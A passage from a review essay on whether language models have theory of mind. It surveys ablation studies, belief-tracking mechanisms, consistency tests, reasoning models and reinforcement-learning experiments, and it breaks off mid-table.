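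One reason for the poor result may be that models respond only slightly differently to the two kinds of story. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, measured the difference in a model that they built from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They placed its units on an artificial sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the brain tend to do. Groups of units with similar preferences then formed on the sheet. The researchers measured each group's preference by d′, the difference between its average responses to two kinds of stimulus divided by their standard deviation:

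| Comparison | d′ | How often the first kind gets the stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and lists of made-up words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Demanding arithmetic and questions about stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| False beliefs and false photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

The percentages assume that the responses follow bell curves of equal width. At 54%, a single response barely indicates whether the model had read about a belief or a photograph, but the difference was statistically reliable across the group's 598 units. The belief stories resemble their controls far more closely than sentences resemble lists of made-up words, so a smaller d′ is unsurprising. The table therefore can't show that the model has less specialised machinery for minds than for arithmetic.

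When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of the face-selective units in the same model's vision system, the model almost completely stopped identifying faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Their causal tests concerned vision, so it is unclear whether the theory-of-mind group plays a comparable role for beliefs.

### A larger set of stories

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) suspected that the earlier localiser had failed because it used so few stories. They also asked whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints.

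They first tested 48 open models with up to 72 billion weights on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. The correlation was 0.68, so scores on one statistically account for about 46% of the variation in the other. Larger models are better at most tasks, which could produce such a correlation without any shared machinery. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did, but the analysis had no similar control for general reasoning.

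For the ablations, the researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 new stories, modelled on material from brain-imaging studies. One set compared false beliefs and desires with photographs and plain descriptions. Another used economic games. In one game, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The theory-of-mind question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he will have. Both questions follow the same story, so a difference in activation can't come from a difference in the number of people.

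They used eight localisers based on these stories to choose units in 20 models, then compared the damage from ablating those units with the damage from ablating an equal number that had hardly responded to the contrast. Ablating the chosen units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the control ablation, though the difference was reliable (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). The control ablation therefore did about three quarters as much damage. The results for pragmatics were similar, with an extra loss of 0.07.

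These averages hide large differences between the sets of stories:

| Stories used to choose the units | Extra loss on theory of mind | Extra loss on pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Irony and deceit | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Moral responsibility | −0.11 | −0.08 |

A negative number means the control ablation did more harm. The extra loss on theory of mind averages less than 0.01 across the seven localisers other than economic games. The games localiser had by far the largest effect, but it was also the only one whose ablation reliably lowered scores on general language.

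The moral stories show that a unit's activation may reliably differ when a story is about someone's intentions, even if the unit doesn't contribute to the answer. The researchers chose units using most of these stories and held back the rest. In at least nine out of ten checks, the chosen units also responded differently to the held-back stories, so the difference was real. But ablating those units did no more harm than ablating the controls.

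### Beliefs and boxes

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics share some machinery, and their ablations support this for the games and the belief stories. But pragmatics is largely about what people think and intend, so the shared units could be specific to reasoning about minds or could serve many other abilities. Averaged over all localisers, the ablations did not damage pragmatics reliably more than general language, though this comparison had a wide margin of error because it used only two language tests.

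A more useful comparison is entity tracking, in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then completes a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". The task requires the model to remember where things are, but it involves no beliefs. The researchers tested 13 of the models on it. For most localisers, including the ones based on beliefs and games, the ablation damaged entity tracking more than it damaged theory of mind or pragmatics, so the selectivity of these units would be below zero if measured against entity tracking.

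Ablating the games units did less harm on analogies, where the models had to choose, for example, which word relates to "bird" as "jacket" relates to "clothing". Some other localisers produced a different pattern altogether. So the ablations did not damage all reasoning equally. The units seem to help a model keep track of things in a text, which false-belief stories also require.

This is evidence against a group of units that deals only with minds, at least among the units that localisers find. But a group of units specific to beliefs could still be hidden among thousands that track objects. Researchers could check by removing the units that matter for boxes from the chosen 1%, then ablating the rest of that 1%.

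### Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer

Han and colleagues avoid the main weakness of localisers by choosing neurons for their influence on the answer instead of their response to a story. They studied six post-trained open models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item comes in two versions with different correct answers. Ali has just won a competition and feels joyful, or has just lost it and feels sad. A neuron's score is:

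score = (activation in first version − activation in second version) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron

If a neuron's activation drops from 0.9 to 0.1 between the versions and the sensitivity is 2, the score is 1.6. Another neuron might change just as much but score 0 because it has no effect on the answer. A localiser that uses only activation would treat the two alike.

The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. While the model did the other tasks, they replaced the activations of these neurons with the ones from the item's other version, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The table gives the average loss in percentage points and the selectivity that follows from it:

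| Neurons chosen with | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.01 | 0.83 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.14 | 0.59 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 1.99 | 0.60 |

This is the best evidence so far that large models develop specialised groups of neurons. The pattern was absent from the much smaller GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but hardly any of the reasoning tasks. Similar wording across tasks of the same kind did not fully explain the pattern.

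Social reasoning is the weakest case, however. Its within-domain loss was the smallest of the four and not significantly larger than the loss on other kinds of task (*p* = 0.07). Altering neurons chosen with *non-social* tasks lowered social scores by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as altering the social neurons did. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero, as Jamaa and colleagues had done with their units. Doing this to the social neurons lowered social scores by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 when the researchers replaced the activations. Part of the larger loss therefore comes from giving the model misleading values.

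The nine social tasks also have little to do with false beliefs. Most are about emotions, relationships or whether an action is acceptable. In the one about beliefs, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside. The model must say whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery, and Ali is never mistaken. The other domains include short programs in which a model has to trace the value of a variable, but no stories about outdated photographs or the contents of boxes. Even a clear result for social reasoning would not have shown whether models have neurons specific to beliefs.

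### A few weights with a large effect

Ablation can also mislead when a small change causes a lot of damage. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for weights that strongly affect answers to theory-of-mind questions but not the prediction of ordinary text. Changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 80,000 out of 8 billion, could noticeably lower its theory-of-mind scores, while random changes did not.

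It is tempting to see these weights as a tiny theory-of-mind module. But the changes also made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and lowered the scores of most of them on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Nor did they affect false beliefs consistently. These are the average scores for two versions of the same 8-billion-weight model:

| Model | Stories | Before | After |
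|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Character is mistaken | 57% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | Character is not mistaken | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Character is mistaken | 78% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Character is not mistaken | 55% | 42% |

In the pretrained model, the change mostly harms answers about false beliefs. In the post-trained version, the same procedure leaves those answers intact and harms answers on the controls, as if the model had become more likely to treat people as mistaken. Testing only the pretrained model would have suggested that the weights were specific to false beliefs.

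Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models represent word order. Rotary positional encoding rotates parts of each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention can account for the distance between two tokens. The sensitive weights mostly affect the parts of the vectors that this encoding relies on, and changing those weights shifts attention to the wrong tokens. Jamba, a model without rotary encoding, had no set of weights whose change clearly lowered its theory-of-mind scores. Its average rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

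The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers tried about 25 different numbers of weights for each model and reported the most damaging one. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's answers about beliefs can depend heavily on a very small part of the model that does a general job. Similarly, a reader who loses track of the order of events in Maxi's story will get his belief wrong.

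### How a model looks up a belief

Ablation shows that a part of a model matters but not what that part computes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation itself, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person knows what the other has done. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer like this:

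1. It labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second person, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels "second person" and "second container" together with the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model forms the same two labels again. Attention uses them to find the matching place in the story and brings back "second drink".
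4. A further lookup uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call each of these lookups a lookback. It works like a coat check, where the attendant uses a ticket number to find the right coat.

To test the third and fourth steps, the researchers ran the model on a second story in which the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's activations at the last token from that run into its run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea", so the activations already carried the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. The activations at those layers must have carried the label "first drink" and not yet any particular word.

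A shortcut based on which words usually go together would be unlikely to produce that answer. In these stories, the models follow a general procedure that works whatever the people, containers and drinks are. But the researchers used only 80 stories in each experiment, and the model had answered all of them correctly, so the results don't explain what happens when a model fails.

Very little of this procedure is specific to minds. A model could use the same steps to work out which box contains the apple, and other researchers have found similar labels in models that keep track of ordinary objects. This fits the ablations by Tsvilodub and colleagues, in which the theory-of-mind units mattered at least as much for boxes as for minds. Errors in such labels might explain why OLMo 2 13B seems to attribute David's mistake to Marta, though Prakash and colleagues did not study that model.

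The mechanism looks most like theory of mind when the story adds a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model then uses another lookback to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. Copying activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink she had used. This lookback could reflect a rule about what people know when they see something, or a more general rule about how information gets from one place to another, which would apply equally to a camera pointed at Carla. Replacing Bob with a camera would be a good control, for the same reason that psychologists gave children the photograph task.

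Even the original stories are easier than the one about Maxi, because Bob and Carla either know what is in a container or don't, and nobody moves or replaces anything afterwards. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also operates in BigToM, a separate set of stories, but their most detailed tests concern knowledge and ignorance rather than false beliefs.

### Encapsulation remains untested

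None of these experiments tests encapsulation, which concerns what can influence a group of units. Ablation shows only what depends on the group. A group that mattered only for false-belief tasks might still draw on anything else in the story.

The sentence about Bob watching Carla comes closest to a test, because it shows that information elsewhere in the text can change the belief the model attributes to Bob. But any plausible theory-of-mind module, including Leslie's mechanism, would need to accept information about who can see what.

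The story in which Seana always texts Ed when she moves something would be a better test. Researchers could copy the activations for the sentence about the texts into a story without that sentence and see whether the model changes its prediction of where Ed will look. If the model encoded the information about the texts but its prediction stayed the same, they could then trace whether that information reached the lookback that retrieves Ed's belief.

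A consistent pattern would be stronger evidence than one such failure. For example, belief tracking might always use statements about what people see but ignore texts, habits and the weather, even when the model used the same facts to answer other questions. The mechanism would then be encapsulated to that extent, even if many of its units also tracked boxes.

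## Whether a model's understanding of minds is coherent

Researchers can also test for encapsulation through a model's behavior, by adding a relevant fact to a story and checking whether the answer changes. A model with a theory of minds should apply the same principles across situations and use relevant facts. An encapsulated module would also be consistent, but it would keep making the same error when the story supplied a fact it couldn't use. Inconsistent answers to two versions of one problem therefore count against both accounts, unless the inconsistency has nothing to do with minds.

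### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single causal model that links mental states to actions. They didn't require that causal model to resemble a human one.

In the first test, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and he likes one or both kinds of fruit. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket does. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always answering "box" would be right about 85% of the time. Even so, a formal model of human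 reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's answers best, ahead of a rule that always chooses the box.

The second test moved the problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Waiting replaced walking, and action and romance replaced apples and oranges, so each fruit problem had an exact counterpart. GPT-4o's answers again agreed best with the full model, but less closely, and the runner-up was a model that ignores beliefs. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the action and asked it to infer the mental states behind it. If GPT-4o had used the same principles in both settings, these correlations would be close to 1:

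| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

A third test compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences in the same setting. Suppose that Jason thinks the box has only apples and walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples. If the researchers then tell GPT-4o that he dislikes apples, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency that Muchovej and colleagues expected, and they concluded that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. That conclusion is too strong, because predictions and inferences can be related without being perfectly consistent.

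The fruit and film problems may also be less equivalent than they look. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might settle for the wrong film but not for the wrong fruit. Jason's desires are also often impossible to determine. If he opens a box that he thinks has both fruits, he might like either, and GPT-4o has to fall back on what people usually like. Most people like both apples and oranges, but tastes in films are more divided. These differences could explain much of the low correlation for desires, though the test is still good evidence that GPT-4o didn't simply apply one formula to both settings.

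### Ullman's altered stories

Earlier doubts about coherence came mostly from changes to familiar stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Ullman made four changes to each story so that the usual answer became wrong:

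| Change | What it tests | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Whether seeing the popcorn affects Sam's belief | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Whether a label informs only people who can read it | 98% |
| A trusted friend told Sam about the popcorn | Whether people learn from what others tell them | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Whether people remember what they did | 87% |
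| The cat's containers are transparent | Whether John can see the cat | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | The same, without the word "transparent" | 97% |
| Mark phones John about moving the cat | Whether people learn from what others tell them | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Whether the model keeps track of who was mistaken | 99% |

GPT-3.5 made the same error whichever fact the story supplied, as an encapsulated module would, but it might just have learned how such stories usually end. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating, instead of what she believes is in the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. An accidental extra space in an earlier version of the prompt had made it favour chocolate, which should not happen if the answer comes from a module for understanding minds.

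Some of the altered stories are also confusing. The phone call story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room. The question about Mark is fairer, and it resembles the one about Marta that OLMo 2 13B gets wrong. Among the models Rivière and colleagues tested, only a tiny Pythia model with 14 million weights made the same error about Marta.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step was missing. They added a few words at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers with the wrong label, and recorded how often GPT-4 gave the right answer:

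| Words added to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

Facts about the woman's perception changed GPT-4's answers, but an extra fact about the container did not. An encapsulated mechanism, one that accepts only information about what people perceive or recognise, would produce this pattern. But Pi and colleagues think GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. To separate the two explanations, one could ask GPT-4 directly whether a person looking at the container would know what was in it. If it answered yes but still got the woman's belief wrong, that would be better evidence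 of encapsulation.

### How reasoning models do

Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of seven of Ullman's eight alterations, since the models may have read the originals in training. They tried two prompts for each alteration and gave half marks for partly correct reasoning. The table separates the two alterations in which John should be able to see the cat from the other five:

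| Model | Five other alterations | Visible cat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The differences between models are uncertain because the middle column has only ten prompts and the last has only four. But these models usually take account of a transparent bag, a friend's advice or a character who can't read. If a module still kept out facts about transparency, the models should have failed the bag stories too.

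In one story that the models failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they can't picture the room. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because Adu might well glance at the chest before noticing the flower on the suitcase. It would be clearer to ask where he thinks the flower is once he has looked around.

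### Better knowledge or better selection

Reasoning could help because the model has learned something new about minds, or because it uses what it already knew more reliably. De Haan and colleagues favour the second explanation. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the toys himself. Claude evidently had the relevant knowledge, though models also sometimes change an answer just because someone questions it.

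Their main argument comes from earlier work which found that models without reasoning training can solve the same problems if they get enough attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

De Haan and colleagues propose testing theory of mind by checking whether a model succeeds at least once in repeated attempts. A model that is right only 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of doing so in 20 attempts. But most false-belief questions have two plausible answers, and guessing between them at random would give a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Researchers would therefore have to grade the explanations as well as the answers.

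De Haan and colleagues also reprint scores from an earlier study by Hyunwoo Kim and others, which used reworded stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 have settings for how much reasoning they do:

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is not mistaken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
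| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to nearly perfect on false beliefs but fell by just as much on true ones. The model answered more often as if people were mistaken, but it didn't get better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. The word "thinks" had a similar effect on OLMo 2 13B. Reasoning improved overall accuracy only for o1, so its benefit isn't always just a shift in bias.

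Some results suggest that long reasoning lowers performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three sets of questions. The hardest set includes beliefs nested four deep (what one person thinks another thinks, and so on). On that set, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers.

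The researchers limited most answers to 2,048 tokens, though, and R1's errors were concentrated among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would fall, so some of the errors may have been unfinished answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning early and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which fits that explanation.

De Haan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off is more informative, because both modes use the same weights. Of the questions about beliefs nested four deep, both modes answered 58 correctly, only the reasoning mode answered another 49 correctly, and only the non-reasoning mode answered another 39 correctly. Each mode therefore missed many questions that the same weights could answer correctly. This supports their view that much of the difference lies in performance, though it doesn't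 rule out that reasoning training sometimes adds knowledge.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

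In an updated version that includes GPT-5, the strongest models got over 95% on the first question, but most lost at least 30 points on the second. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 84.1% on the second question. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on what characters know and 28.9% on what they will do. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must usually have predicted that Mary would report mould she doesn't know about. Similarly, Leslie and Polizzi's 4-year-olds correctly said where Sally thought the kitten was, but wrongly predicted what she would do.

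Reminding Llama of Mary's mental state raised its score on actions to 63.2%. A distinction in *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) may help explain this. They separate deciding whether a problem requires thinking about someone's mind from the reasoning that follows, and argue that most tests make the first step obvious. The question about Mary's next action doesn't mention her mind, so the model has to recognize without prompting that it needs to consider it.

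Llama improved a lot when given a reminder, which suggests that its problem was partly one of performance. But every main character in these stories is unaware of the crucial fact. A program that always answered "no" to the first question and always chose the action that fits an unaware character would get both right, and a reminder could just push a model towards that choice. A version in which Mary has already opened the can would be a true-belief control.

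### Scores in 2026

Models now do very well on the classic stories. All five models that De Haan and colleagues tested got full marks on the ordinary Sally and Anne task. On harder tests, the results depend on what a model has to do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models and people could plan actions that would give someone a false belief. Its statistics imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1.

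Models do less well when they have to set out everyone's beliefs. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is away. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but is wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Across 895 stories, the best model scored 61.6% at listing the relevant beliefs, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and only had to classify them, the best scored 86%. The models had particular trouble judging who had access to which information.

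However, the standard for a complete list is debatable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after the researchers compared several models with human annotations of 21 stories. A model could lose marks for leaving out a belief that another reader would also consider unimportant.

Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeToM*, tested something closer to the revision of a theory: whether a new piece of evidence should change a character's belief. Noor thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. If the foam tastes of almonds, she should change her mind, but a carton of almond milk standing nearby isn't enough. These are the best scores, with those of three graduate students for comparison:

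| Question | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Should the belief change? | 86.1% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 94.3% |
| What does the character believe now? | 75.4% (Kimi-K2-Thinking) | 93.8% |

The models often changed the character's belief in response to noticeable but weak evidence. Encapsulation predicts the opposite error, letting in too little information. The models also weren't always consistent. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored only 67.4% on whether the belief should change, although anyone who knows what Noor believes now can tell whether she has changed her mind.

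None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

### Evidence about a particular mind

In a game against the same opponent, a player can learn how that opponent thinks. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program anticipated how the player would react to its choices. The models saw the history of the game in their prompts, and in one condition they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

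| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Gemini's payoff also rose a lot, even though its predictions were worse than guessing, so a higher payoff doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, which may account for part of the gain.

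A version of rock-paper-scissors gives better evidence of learning about a particular mind. Players faced three opponents for 40 rounds each, and the opponents differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human players.

Worked examples in a prompt can have a narrower effect. Saxena and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B an answered question from a similar story before asking about characters like Mary. Its score on predicting what they would do rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its score on judging whether their actions were reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Mary is likely to pay for the mouldy crisps because she doesn't know about the mould, and paying is reasonable for the same reason. If the example had improved the model's grasp of that reason, both scores should have risen. The model seems more likely to have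 learned which kind of answer to give.

Even a skilled opponent or a character who can't read has an ordinary human psychology. A harder test would describe someone whose mind follows a different rule, such as a man who always believes that his belongings are wherever he would like them to be. The model would have to work out where he would look, what would surprise him and what he would tell a friend. If it could repeat the rule but kept predicting that he would look where he last saw his keys, the description would not be affecting its reasoning about minds. If it applied the rule to every question, it could at least reason about an unfamiliar psychology, although its weights would not have changed.

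## What further training changes

Once pretraining is over, any further training is the nearest thing a language model has to a child's later experience. Suppose that a pretrained model usually predicts that people will look where an object really is, and its developers then reward it for correct answers about false beliefs. Its scores will probably rise, but that could happen in several ways:

- Revised theory: the model learns that beliefs depend on what people have seen. It should then improve on unfamiliar kinds of story too, without getting worse at true beliefs.
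- Reset parameter: the model moves from one existing option to another, such as from expecting people to be right to expecting them to be mistaken. This would change its answers in many kinds of story at once and could make it worse at true beliefs.
- Added shortcut: the model learns a rule that happens to work for the training stories. It gains little elsewhere, and loses if it applies the rule where it doesn't fit.

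In all the experiments below, the characters in the training stories have ordinary human psychology, so the results can show whether a model extends its understanding of minds, but not whether it would give up a basic principle.

### Rewarding answers about nested beliefs

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 were in the style of Hi-ToM, a set of template stories in which several people enter a room, move an object and leave one by one. These questions covered up to three levels of belief, as in "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carla thinks the tomato is?" The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, whose creators used a search program to find stories that models get wrong.

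For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning and an answer. A program gave 2 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, plus 1 for the correct format or −1 for an incorrect one. Training then made the responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. If all 16 had the correct format and four had the right answer, those four would score 3, the others would score −1, and the average would be 0. Training would then favour whatever had produced the four right answers, even if it was faulty reasoning, because the program never checked the reasoning.

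On Hi-ToM, the long-text version of the 7B model improved from 40.7% to 84.5%, well above GPT-4o's 69.0%. The 0.5B model rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four levels of belief, although the training set contained no such questions. The training hardly changed the ordinary 7B model's score on school maths problems, which was 92.0% before and 91.6% afterwards.

Three months later, Sarangi and Salam reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025). They trained the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B in a similar way on Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM (a set of conversations that people join and leave), using each set alone and every combination. The model improved greatly on the sets it was trained on, but not on the others. Training on ExploreToM even lowered its FANToM score from 27.0% to 14.5%.

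### Why one model transferred and the other didn't

The transfer ratio (the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained ones) makes the disagreement easier to see. For Lu and colleagues' models, the untrained test is ToMi, a set of short stories about moved objects. The second column averages the gains on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, in percentage points:

| Model | Gain on trained sets | Gain on ToMi | Transfer ratio |
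|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 36.7 | 24.9 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 31.7 | 19.3 | 0.61 |
| 7B for long texts | 49.4 | 26.2 | 0.53 |

The scores in Sarangi and Salam's study give very different ratios. The last four columns show the transfer ratio to each untrained set:

| Trained on | Gain on that set | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 38.5 | – | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
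| FANToM | 64.5 | −0.04 | – | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| ExploreToM | 27.6 | −0.26 | −0.45 | – | 0.03 |

Much of the difference comes from which unseen test is used. ToMi's stories consist of sentences such as "Hunter exited the hall", like Hi-ToM's, so a model could do well on ToMi by using what it had learned from Hi-ToM's templates. OpenToM has longer stories written by a language model, and some of its questions require a further step, such as working out whether a character would think a container has become fuller.

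The effect of training also depended on the question's format. After training on FANToM's two-option questions about false beliefs, the model's score on them rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when Sarangi and Salam asked it to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, its score fell from 43.0% to 40.9%. A model that kept track of who had heard what should be able to do both. The starting score of 27% was also well below the 50% or so expected from random guessing. The model must usually have preferred the wrong option, so reversing its preference would have raised its score to 73%. Some of the gain may therefore be closer to resetting a parameter than to gaining new understanding.

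The ratios also depend on the baseline. Those above compare the trained models with an untrained model that also reasons step by step. If the baseline were an untrained model that answered directly, training on Hi-ToM would appear to raise the score on lists by 16 points, a transfer ratio of 0.38. But step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for 13 of those points.

Training length seems less important. Sarangi and Salam trained on their questions ten times and Lu and colleagues only twice, and repetition can encourage a model to memorise. But scores on the untrained sets stayed roughly flat throughout training, rather than rising at first and then falling, as they should have if too much repetition were the main problem. Stopping earlier would therefore probably not have produced much transfer.

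### A rule that solves Hi-ToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, offer a better explanation. They showed a language model some questions from each of eight theory-of-mind datasets, asked it to suggest simple rules for answering, and tested those rules on other questions. If a rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, they counted the dataset as prone to shortcuts. They also checked for giveaways in the wording, such as the length of the right option.

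Hi-ToM did worst. Always answering with the object's location at the time a particular character left the room gives the correct answer to 95% of its questions, and to 99% of those with three or four levels of belief. ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi also had shortcuts. Both earlier studies therefore trained only on sets with shortcuts, and Lu and colleagues also tested theory of mind only on such sets. Sarangi and Salam's main test on a set they hadn't trained on used OpenToM, one of the four that passed.

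This would also explain a strange pattern in Sarangi and Salam's results. They trained separate copies of the model on different levels of Hi-ToM:

| Levels in training | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
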